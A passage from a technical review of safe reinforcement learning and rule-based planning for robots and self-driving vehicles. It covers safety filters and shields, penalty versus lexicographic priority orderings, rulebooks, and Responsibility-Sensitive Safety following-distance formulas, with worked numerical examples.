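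A third problem arises when the learner lacks information about the filter. The tank's shield blocks any change to the valve setting for three seconds after the previous change. A learner that receives only the water level will find that "open" at 50 liters sometimes opens the valve and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore include the shield's state, here the valve timer, in the learner's input. They also require the shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, because otherwise the learner's environment would keep changing.

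Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small car that has over 40 sensor readings. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. One of the two safety filters simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can safely come almost to a standstill. The other uses a neural network's estimate of how safe the state is.

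Over five training runs per task, the car with the simulation-based filter never hit anything. The network-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered training methods. Both filtered learners matched or beat the final rewards of the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the simulation-based filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher reward, probably because a learner trying to go fast near a wall otherwise wastes much of its training on crashes. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results suggest that a fairly permissive filter may be enough in practice.

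### PS2-RL: a larger safe region first

Engineers cannot exactly compute a perfect filter for a machine with ten state variables, so the practical goal is to make the filter less restrictive. PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, does this in two phases. It first trains a backup policy to rescue the machine from as many states as possible, then trains the task policy inside the region that the backup makes safe.

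As with the backup sets described earlier, the backup has to bring the machine into a small certified base set, such as steady driving in the middle of a lane, within a time limit. In the first phase, a run that reaches the base set safely after $N$ steps gets a reward of $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ slightly below 1, and a run that breaks the safety rule gets nothing. With $\beta = 0.98$, the reward is 0.82 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.36 after 50. The backup therefore learns to avoid violations and arrive quickly, so it can reach the base set in time from more states. It needs no proof of its own, because the filter uses it only where a simulation shows that it works.

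The second phase adds a barrier filter as the task policy's final layer, in a form that lets the training algorithm compute gradients through it. A gradient shows how a small change in each of the network's outputs would affect the reward, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the network.

When the robot is 3 meters from the wall, the layer cuts a proposed speed toward the wall from 1.8 meters per second to 1.0 and leaves the proposed speed along the wall at 0.7. Raising the 1.8 to 1.9 would not change the robot's motion, so the gradient for that output is zero. Raising the 0.7 to 0.8 would move the robot faster along the wall, so the gradient for that output is useful. The network therefore learns to choose the best speed along the wall when the layer limits its speed toward it. A network trained without the layer would have learned what works when the robot moves toward the wall at 1.8,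 which never happens once the layer is added.

Yun and colleagues prove that the network and layer together are safe for any network, trained or not, if the machine starts inside the region and its equations of motion are known exactly. They also prove that, with enough capacity, the two together can approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the barrier conditions. The best policy of this kind is the best safe policy overall only if the backup's region is large enough to allow that policy, which is why the first phase matters.

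### Lane keeping and a drone's loop

In the first test, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path at 5 meters per second for 20 seconds. The path swung 2.5 meters to each side, but the safety rule allowed only 1.8 meters, so no vehicle could follow the whole path safely. Even a vehicle that followed the path exactly within that limit and drove along the limit elsewhere would have an average error of about 0.35 meters. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds and tested every policy in 1,000 episodes.

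| Training method | Sideways error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with a learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% |
| Low penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 0.52 m | 30.0% |
| Conventional barrier function, on throughout | 1.75 m | 100% |
| Training without a filter, switch to a backup added later | 0.68 m | 97.8% |

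The learned backup could recover from 33% of the states on a test grid, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one. With this larger recoverable region, the task policy cut its sideways error almost in half. Its speed error was larger, at 0.80 meters per second compared with 0.43, because the reward weighted sideways errors about 19 times as heavily as speed errors. In a separate test that allowed three seconds instead of one to reach the base set, the learned backup's region covered 98% of the largest possible safe set at a speed of 5 meters per second.

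A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight of the penalty during training to keep average violations under a limit. It tracked the path as well as PS2-RL did, but only by leaving the lane in most episodes. The high penalty produced no violations in 10,000 test episodes, with about twice the error of PS2-RL. That is a measured rate, and it did not carry over to a second task, where the same approach broke the rule in about 0.1% of episodes. (The next section treats penalties as a way of ranking goals.)

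In the second task, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop with a full flip. The top of the loop was at 3.5 meters, above the 3-meter ceiling. PS2-RL kept every episode safe, with a position error of 0.59 meters compared with 1.34 meters for the hand-designed backup. Near the ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 69% of test states and the hand-designed one from 36%. Training the backup took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the task policy took nearly 13 hours. After training, each decision took less than a millisecond.

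### What happens without the layer

Yun and colleagues then tested their best quadrotor policy with the layer switched off. The drone flew above the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 meters at its highest point, almost exactly how far the loop extends above the ceiling. The network had apparently learned to output commands for the whole loop, leaving the layer to keep the drone below the ceiling. This fits the way the layer passes gradients, since training doesn't push the network to reduce commands that the layer will cut back anyway.

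Tracking also got worse. The position error rose from 0.50 to 0.84 meters, even though the drone could now follow the loop above the ceiling, because the policy's commands were suited only to a drone with the layer.

In the opposite test, they trained a network without the layer and added the layer only for the flight. Every episode was safe, as the theorem guarantees, but the errors in position, speed and orientation were 1.7 to 1.8 times as large as with PS2-RL. A policy trained without a filter keeps requesting maneuvers that it can't carry out, and it was never trained on the ones it has to carry out instead. In the lane-keeping test, when the backup switch was added after training, the vehicle ran along the edge of the lane and swerved abruptly each time the backup took over.

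The two tests used one trained policy on one simulated task, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. They still show that the learned policy comes to depend on its filter, so engineers should test and approve the two as a unit. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) follows this principle for competing robots. It uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns strategies that rarely need an override.

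### Training a policy to manage without its filter

Some engineers want to remove the filter after training. A walking robot has little computing power to spare, and noise in its position estimates can make a filter act at the wrong moments. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a barrier filter during training together with a penalty on the network's original proposal, so that the network learns to satisfy the barrier condition itself. The penalty has two parts:

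$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\!\big(\nabla h^{\top} v + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + \Big( e^{-\|v - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2} - 1 \Big) ,$$

where $v$ is the proposed velocity and $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the filtered one. The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The second grows with the size of the correction but never costs more than 1 point. For the robot 3 meters from the wall, with $\sigma = 0.5$, a proposal of 1.8 meters per second costs $0.8 + 0.92 = 1.72$ points and a proposal of 1.1 costs 0.14.

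They compared four ways of training a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, and measured success in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, a robot trained with only the filter did worse than a robot that had never had one. The unfiltered robot had experienced collisions, while the filtered one had learned that it could drive straight at an obstacle and nothing bad would happen.

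With the filter off, most of the improvement comes from the penalty. Training with both the penalty and the filter raised success by less than a percentage point, which could be chance over 1,000 tests. The filter did prevent collisions during training and speed up learning. Its benefit to the finished policy was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With the filter off, the policy trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

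Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with both can operate safely without a filter, but their figures support a weaker claim, since switching the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. They also ran policies trained this way on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles when operators commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed steps 0.3 meters high on which a robot with ordinary training stumbled. These demonstrations show that the training transfers to a real machine, but Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for them.

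The table also supports using the penalty even when the filter will stay on. The penalty made almost no difference to success while the filter was running, but if the filter fails, a policy trained with the penalty still succeeds in 93% of environments, compared with 39% for a policy that relied on the filter alone.

### Removing a shield gradually

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that can't observe their exact state. For example, a robot in a maze may only be able to narrow its location to five cells. The shield tracks every state the robot could be in and allows an action only if the robot can stay safe afterwards from every one of them. Building the shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

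The tests used six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit while evading a faster robot. On average, an unshielded learner broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and another 1,023 times after training. A learner with a permanent shield never broke the rule.

The shield usually sped up learning as well, because the robot survived long enough to find a reward. In one maze, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. The shield helped less in the evasion task, since it mostly blocked collisions that were unlikely anyway, and a shielded robot moving at random reached the exit only 8% of the time. The shield lowered performance in a task where a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover often reached the goal by risking running out of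 fuel, while the shielded one kept turning back to recharge and ran out of time.

Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. When they switched it off all at once, the learner broke the rule 1,867 times during the rest of training and 502 times afterwards. When they applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, it broke the rule 27 times and 5 times, respectively. The gradual method lets through an occasional unsafe action while the shield still blocks most of them, so the learner encounters the consequences and adjusts before the shield is gone.

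Gradually removing the shield works only by allowing some violations, so it suits a simulator better than a public road. Carr and colleagues recommend it for shields that are stricter than necessary, where some forbidden states are unfortunate but not dangerous. They also see an advantage for verification, because engineers can then analyze the finished network without the shield.

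## Priority orderings: strict order, penalties, thresholds and rulebooks

A safety filter puts the guaranteed requirements first, because the learned policy can choose only from actions the filter allows. This ordering is sufficient as long as some action satisfies every guaranteed rule. When every action breaks a rule, or when the options differ only in how likely they are to break one, engineers must decide how to weigh safety against speed and comfort.

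### Four ways to put safety first

Let $V$ measure how badly an option breaks the safety rules, and let $T$ be its travel time. Engineers can prioritize safety over speed in four ways.

| Method | What the planner minimizes |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | $T$, among options with $V = 0$ |
| Weighted penalty | $T + wV$ |
| Lexicographic order | $V$, then $T$ among the options that tie on $V$ |
| Lexicographic order with a tolerance | $\max(V - \gamma,\, 0)$, then $T$ among the options that tie |

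In a lexicographic order, a lower goal is used only to choose between options that tie on every higher goal. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first letter.

Suppose a van has broken down in front of a delivery truck. The truck can wait for the lane to clear or cross a solid line to drive around the van. It chooses the option with the lower total penalty, where crossing the line adds 100 points and each second adds one. The truck therefore waits if waiting would take 90 seconds longer than driving around, but crosses the line if it would take 110 seconds longer. As with the red-light penalties described earlier, a larger penalty increases the delay needed to make the truck cross but doesn't rule out crossing.

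A large enough penalty does work if violations come in whole units and the possible gain has a limit. If no plan can save more than ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, a penalty of 40,000 per violation outweighs any time saving. But if the engineers measure violations in meters across the line, crossing by one centimeter adds a penalty of only 400 points, and the truck will do it to save seven minutes, or 420 seconds. A heavier penalty makes the worthwhile violations smaller but doesn't eliminate them. It can also make a learned policy too cautious, as happened in the lane-keeping test described earlier.

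A hard constraint can't be traded against other goals, but it also can't rank the options when all of them break the rule. If the truck is already across the line, no plan has $V = 0$, so the constraint rules out every plan. Under a lexicographic order, with $V$ measured as time across the line, the truck would return to its lane as soon as it could.

### Strict order and small risks

When outcomes are uncertain, $V$ becomes a probability or an average, and exact ties almost never occur. Suppose the truck has three possible routes.

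| Route | Chance of a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Back roads | 1.0 in a million | 60 minutes |
| Freeway | 1.1 in a million | 10 minutes |
| Shortcut | 20 in a million | 8 minutes |

Under a strict order, the truck takes the back roads, which adds 50 minutes and lowers its collision risk by 0.1 in a million. That trade makes sense only if avoiding one collision is worth at least 500 million minutes of delay, or about 950 years. The truck would take the back roads even if the trip lasted a week, because a strict order sets no limit on the delay. Nobody can estimate collision risks to within 0.1 in a million, so errors in the estimates would often decide the route.

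With a weighted penalty, the choice depends on the weight. At 10 million minutes per collision, the freeway wins with the lowest score, $10 + 11 = 21$, compared with 70 for the back roads and 208 for the shortcut. At 100,000 minutes per collision, the shortcut narrowly wins.

With a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the shortcut is over the limit and the back roads and the freeway tie on safety, so the truck takes the freeway. A hard limit at the same level would lead to the same choice, unless a storm raised the risk of every route above it. The hard limit would then rule out all three routes, while the lexicographic order would pick the one that exceeds the limit by the least.

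The tolerance should be a fixed level, not a maximum difference between two options. Suppose engineers treat two risks as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1 in a million. Three routes have risks of 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16 in a million and take 30, 20 and 10 minutes. The 20-minute route beats the 30-minute one because they tie on risk and it is faster, and the 10-minute route beats the 20-minute one for the same reason. But the 30-minute route beats the 10-minute one because their risks differ by 0.16 in a million, so every route loses to one of the others.

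### Many small risks

A tolerance for each decision adds up over many decisions. If a truck makes 100,000 independent decisions, each with a collision risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one collision is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 63\% .$$

At one decision a second, that takes about 28 hours of driving. Most decisions would carry much less risk than the limit. But a planner that treats all risks below the limit as equal will accept risk up to the limit whenever doing so saves a second.

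One reply is to set the risk limit for a whole trip. A ten-hour trip with one decision per second has 36,000 decisions, so a trip limit of 1 in 100,000 allows an average risk of about 3 in 10 billion per decision. With a risk budget like the one Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, the planner can save most of the allowed risk for one difficult merge.

With a trip budget, risk still accumulates across the fleet, since 100,000 trips at that limit again give a 63% chance of at least one collision. The operator therefore has to start from the acceptable risk for the whole fleet and derive the trip budget from it. If the target is one fatal accident in a billion hours, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, a ten-hour trip gets a budget of 1 in 100 million.

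A budget also leaves any risk within it unpenalized. A truck that is one minute from the depot with most of its budget left could pull into a dangerous gap to arrive two seconds sooner. Engineers can prevent this by combining a cap on the trip's total risk with a weighted penalty for risk below the cap. They also need a rule for a truck that uses up its budget after eight hours. Stopping on a freeway is dangerous too, so the truck has to choose the option that exceeds the budget by the least.

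### Learning with ranked goals

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the lexicographic order to learning. The learner receives several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed, and looks for a policy that maximizes the first reward, then, among the policies that do so, maximizes the second, and so on down the list. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed two families of algorithms, one that estimates the value of each action and one that adjusts the policy's parameters directly. They proved that these algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

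The action-value approach is easy to illustrate. Suppose a learner has two estimates for each action, one for each reward:

| Action | Safety estimate | Speed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.101 | 2 |
| Coast | −0.103 | 5 |
| Accelerate | −0.400 | 9 |

If braking and coasting are in fact equally safe, the learner should coast. A strict comparison would make it brake because the safety estimates differ by 0.002, which is only noise. The learner should therefore allow some slack, $\tau$, by keeping every action whose safety estimate is within $\tau$ of the best one. The slack has to be larger than the noise but smaller than any real difference in safety, which here is about 0.3. With $\tau = 0.05$, the learner rules out accelerating, then chooses coasting over braking because it is faster.

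Convergence proofs for ordinary action-value learning require the learner to keep trying every action in every state while the corrections to its estimates shrink at a suitable rate. A ranked learner also needs estimates accurate enough to tell real differences from ties. These requirements suit a long run in a simulator, but convergence describes only the end of that run. A ranked learner may break the safety rule many times before it converges, whereas a shield prevents violations from the first step.

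Engineers may also choose a larger slack to trade a little safety for a lot of speed. These losses accumulate in the same way as the risks above. With a discount factor of 0.99, giving up as much as $\tau$ at every step can lead to a total loss of up to $100\tau$. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers learning with thresholds of this general kind.

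### Rulebooks

A driverless vehicle may have dozens of rules, and engineers may have no good reason to rank every pair. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a more flexible system that they developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order among them. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and larger for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road.

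The choice of measure matters most when the car has to break the rule. A speed-limit rule that scores 1 for any speeding gives the car no reason to slow down once it has gone over the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as possible.

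A rulebook can relate two rules in three ways, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying in the drivable area and respecting lane direction can have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals may be incomparable, which means that the rulebook doesn't specify their relative importance.

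To compare two outcomes $x$ and $y$, the planner looks at every rule that $x$ breaks more than $y$ does. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for each of these rules, $x$ does better on some rule with higher priority:

$$\forall r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \;\; \exists\, r' > r \;\text{ such that }\; r'(x) < r'(y) .$$

If this holds for $x$ against $y$ but not for $y$ against $x$, then $x$ is strictly better. When the rules form a single line from most to least important, the result is the ordinary lexicographic order. Censi and colleagues proved that the comparison never forms a cycle, so any finite set of options has at least one best option.

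### Crossing a line to avoid a pedestrian

Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second when a pedestrian steps into its lane 12 meters ahead. Braking at 8 meters per second squared, the car needs 14 meters to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 12} \approx 5.7 \text{ meters per second}.$$

The next lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the car's lane. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above not crossing the line, and puts comfort and delay below both. Comfort and delay are incomparable. The scores below are illustrative.

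| Path | Impact speed squared | Seconds across the line | Discomfort | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 33 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Swerve and return quickly | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Swerve and return slowly | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve and slow down | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Returning quickly is strictly better than braking in the lane. It breaks the line rule but does better on the collision rule, which has higher priority. It is also better than returning slowly, because spending three fewer seconds across the line outranks any amount of discomfort.

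Returning quickly and slowing down tie on the top two rules. Returning quickly is less comfortable and slowing down takes longer, but the rulebook doesn't rank comfort against delay, so it allows both paths. The developer can choose either one or add a priority. If comfort ranks above delay, the car slows down. If the two rules have equal rank, the developer can merge them into a weighted sum. With one penalty point for each unit of discomfort and each second of delay, returning quickly scores 3 and slowing down scores 5, so the car returns quickly.

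The car crosses the line here even though no one wrote an exception for pedestrians. A hard rule against crossing would need that exception, and others for fallen trees, burst pipes and police officers waving traffic through.

### When no plan meets the top rules

If a car is coming the other way, swerving also causes a collision, so a filter built from hard constraints would have no allowed action. Censi and colleagues designed their system without a notion of infeasibility, because a car has to do something even if every outcome is terrible. Minimum-violation planning searches for the outcome that breaks the rules least, considering higher-priority rules first.

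Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, connect this idea to control barrier functions. Their planner turns every rule into a barrier condition and looks for commands that satisfy them all. If there are none, it relaxes the rules with the lowest priority, minimizes how much the car breaks them, and tries again, continuing up the list until it finds a solution. If a pedestrian is in the lane, it might give up the minimum speed first and then the lane boundary, while still enforcing the collision rule. It never relaxes the physical limits of the brakes and steering. The method requires any two rules to be either ranked or equal in priority, so engineers have to resolve incomparable pairs beforehand.

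Xiao and colleagues also use the planner to judge recorded driving. A recorded drive fails if the planner can find a path that breaks the rules less. This is fairer than counting violations, because a driver who crossed a line to avoid a child would pass.

Minimum-violation planning is a fallback for situations outside the filter's guarantee. If someone sprints into the road faster than the filter's environment model allows, the proof no longer applies. With its rules ranked by priority, the truck would still brake hard and cross a lane line if that helped, although nobody has proved that it would avoid a collision.

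The ranking can be wrong. Censi and colleagues describe a car that has to hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the object. The same order could be disastrous if a pedestrian runs into the road and the law puts the pedestrian at fault, because the car would hit the pedestrian rather than scrape a parked car. Engineers could avoid this by ranking a rule against harming people above both collision rules.

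### Searching for the best plan

A rulebook determines which of two plans is better, but a planner still has to find the best of an enormous number of plans. The usual way to follow a lexicographic order is the preemptive method, which solves one problem per rule. It minimizes violations of the top rule, then violations of the next rule without letting the first get worse, and so on. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues argue in *Lexicographic Descent* that this method is shortsighted because it ignores the lower rules while working on the top one, and can settle on a plan that later steps cannot improve. A weighted sum takes all the rules into account at once, but it lets a gain on a lower rule make up for a violation of a higher one. No other scoring formula can fix this in general, because no single real-valued score can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities.

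Lexicographic Descent changes the weights during the search. At step $k$, it tries to reduce

$$F_k(x) = r_0(x) + \sum_{i \ge 1} w_i(k)\, r_i(x), \qquad w_i(k) \to 0 ,$$

where $r_0$ is the top rule and the weights of lower rules shrink faster. Early in the search, all the rules help to steer the plan. Later, the top rule dominates. Penlington and colleagues proved that the search approaches plans where no small change would reduce violations of the top rule. The preemptive method has the same guarantee, and in both cases a very different plan might still be better.

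On a small test problem, the search found the best solution more often when the weights shrank more slowly. It succeeded from 2.5% of 10,000 random starting points when the weights shrank quickly, 73.5% when they shrank more slowly, and 100% when they shrank slowest.

Penlington and colleagues then compared the two methods on 150 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo, another self-driving company. The simulated car had five rules, ranked from avoiding collisions down to staying in its lane. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The methods tied in 117 scenarios, but Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations of all five rules. The preemptive method's violations came from a few scenarios, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

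Another test used 15 versions of a scenario in which a vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. With the preemptive method, the car stayed behind the jam every time. With Lexicographic Descent, it moved into the free lane in 14 versions, and its drive ranked higher than the preemptive method's in 13. In the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. Lexicographic Descent also had a higher average violation of the top rule, which covers clearance as well as collisions (0.0038 compared with 0.00006).

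This may be partly because the planner stopped after 480 steps, when each rule's weight was only about 2.2 times the next one's. The collision rule therefore counted about 22 times as much as lane keeping, so the car was still following a weighted sum that could trade higher-priority rules against lower ones.

### Ranking rounded violations

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, round rule violations so that a fixed weighted sum works. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Like a rulebook, it can measure how badly a path breaks a rule. They sort the violations into a limited number of intervals, so that small differences disappear. For example, engineers may see no practical difference between exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 and by 1 kilometer per hour,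 while an excess of 10 is clearly worse.

In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The collision score $c$ is 0 or 1, the progress score $p$ runs from 0 to 6, and the lane score $l$ runs from 0 to 3. The total is

$$s = 32c + 4p + l .$$

The lower rules can never outweigh a collision, because their combined score is at most $4 \times 6 + 3 = 27$. The best path passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, and it scores $4 + 1 = 5$. A path that stays in the lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48. The 40,000-point penalty for the truck worked on the same principle, because violations came in whole units and the gain had a limit.

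Rounding can reverse the intended order. If one interval for progress runs from 5 to 7, violations of 5.1 and 6.9 tie and the lane rule decides between them, even though violations of 6.9 and 7.1, which are much closer together, don't tie. In tests on 10,000 random problems with eight ranked rules, the average error shrank as the number of intervals grew.

Halder and colleagues also ran their planner with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. A preemptive planner with the same underlying solver failed to find an acceptable plan in 51.3% of them. In the rest, the two planners found almost equally good plans, but the preemptive one took 4.9 seconds on average, while theirs took 0.38. The high failure rate is due more to the solver than to preemptive planning in general. The plan from each stage always satisfies the limits for the next one, so an acceptable plan exists, but the solver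 searches by random sampling and can miss it. Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for the simulated car, which takes a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

In one scenario, a car was waiting to turn left at a busy intersection when an ambulance came up from behind. The car moved aside, returned to its lane, and later braked hard when another driver cut in. Making way for the ambulance ranked third among the 12 rules, below respecting the vehicle's physical limits and avoiding collisions but above staying in the lane. A ranked rule can therefore cover a requirement that is poorly suited to a guarantee, although there is no proof that the planner will always make the car give way.

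### Rulebooks with risk limits

The original rulebooks compare outcomes after they have happened. A planner has to choose beforehand, so Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a measure of risk $\rho$ and a tolerance $\gamma$. The score for a plan $\tau$ becomes

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\} ,$$

where $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation of the rule under that plan. All plans below the tolerance tie, and lower rules decide between them. Because the tolerance is a fixed level, the ranking has no circles like the one among the three routes.

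In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car traveling at 15 meters per second approaches people on a sidewalk 25 meters ahead. Some of them might step into the road, and they are more likely to if the car slows down, because they may think it is giving way.

| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Impact speed squared if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 |
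| Keep going, 1 meter out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 |

If the engineers tolerate no risk of collision and no departure from the lane, the car brakes to a stop for every group of people on a sidewalk. If they accept a collision risk of 0.1%, it keeps going. If they set a stricter limit on collision risk but let the car leave its lane by a meter, it moves over.

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely and only slightly less severe, even though it looks cautious. It still ranks first if the engineers judge each plan by its worst case and set the tolerance between 175 and 225, which means accepting an impact at 13 meters per second but not at 15. Every version has the same priorities, with collisions at the top. The tolerances and risk measures determine what the car does, so publishing the order of the rules without them would reveal little about its behavior.

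*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the best plan. The algorithm divides the possible plans into regions and discards any region that cannot contain the best plan. If it runs out of time, it returns the best plan it has found and a bound on how much better another plan could be. The bound is valid if engineers know how quickly the risk can change between similar plans.

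The test simulated a merge between two vehicles on a highway, with 200 random versions of how the other drivers might react. The rules, in order of priority, covered collisions, forcing the rear driver to brake, the time gap to the other vehicles, and comfort. The algorithm found a plan that met the top three rules and exceeded the comfort limit by 0.40, compared with 0.60 for the starting plan. It took about 50 milliseconds, not counting the simulations needed to evaluate the risks. Wongpiromsarn used samples to estimate how quickly the risks change, so the bound is weaker in this test than in the theorem.

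A plan meets a rule if it stays within the rule's tolerance. The collision rule allows an average overlap between vehicles of 1.5 centimeters in the worst 5% of the 200 versions, which is ten of them. A plan would meet this rule even if the vehicles collided in one version, as long as they overlapped by no more than 15 centimeters. The gap rule requires three seconds between vehicles but allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of versions. These settings are for a demonstration, and the published plan may not have collided in any version. But a company using such settings could truthfully report that its trucks satisfy the collision rule even if its plans allowed a crash in one merge out of 200.

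### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues say that national regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities. Developers would then fill in what the regulations leave open. Three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference in the original rulebook: adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore rank only collisions, lane boundaries and traffic signals, and leave each company to rank comfort against delay. Adding a rule at the top, however, could overturn the regulator's choices. Countries could share a basic rulebook and add local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

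The order also limits what a car can learn from data. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some settings from local driving, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle. They argue that even tampered data cannot compromise safety, because the safety rules rank higher. This holds only if the safety rules and their detectors don't depend on the same data. The order must also be strict, because a tolerance in a safety rule lets lower rules increase risk within that tolerance.

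There is little evidence that people agree with any particular order. Wongpiromsarn takes the rulebook in the sidewalk example from earlier research on people's preferences, which found that people disagree about the best way to drive. They could disagree about particular maneuvers, for example because they accept different amounts of risk, and still agree that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in a lane. Researchers would have to ask about priorities and risk tolerance separately to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement.

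Some conflicting requirements have no obvious ranking. Wongpiromsarn points out that on a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic could each raise the risk of an accident. A regulator could hardly tell companies to rank the speed limit lower, and a company that did so on its own would be programming its cars to break the law.

People also need to understand a rulebook to debate it publicly. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret rules written in signal temporal logic. Regulators could instead review examples of what a car would do, such as the four plans for passing people on a sidewalk, and approve the tolerances along with the priority order.

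## Self-driving vehicles: safe-distance formulas and rule layers over learned planners

A regulator approving a tolerance for following distance needs to know how the company chose it. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formulas calculate a safe following distance from assumptions about reaction times and braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

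RSS formalizes five rules. A car must not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where its view is limited and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

### What the rules promise

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that a car following RSS will never cause a crash and will make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The car could still be in a crash, since it can't stop every other driver from hitting it. They also prove that if every road user followed the rules, there would be no crashes.

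*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes this as a kind of contract. The proof that a car is safe assumes that others behave responsibly, and a second argument shows that the car does too, so others can make the same assumption about it. Each rule combines a condition the car can check now, such as a minimum distance, with a "proper response", such as braking, that keeps the car safe if the condition holds when the response begins.

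### The minimum following distance

Suppose a car is following another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car is accelerating and takes a moment to react. Let $v_f$ and $v_r$ be the speeds of the front and rear cars. If the front car brakes at $b_f$, it travels a distance of $v_f^2/(2b_f)$ before stopping.

During its response time $\rho$, the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ and covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$. Its speed is then $v_r + a\rho$. If it brakes at $b_r$, it needs a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/(2b_r)$ to stop. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

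$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\} .$$

If the front car is assumed to brake harder than the rear car, comparing their stopping points is enough. After their speeds become equal, the front car is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

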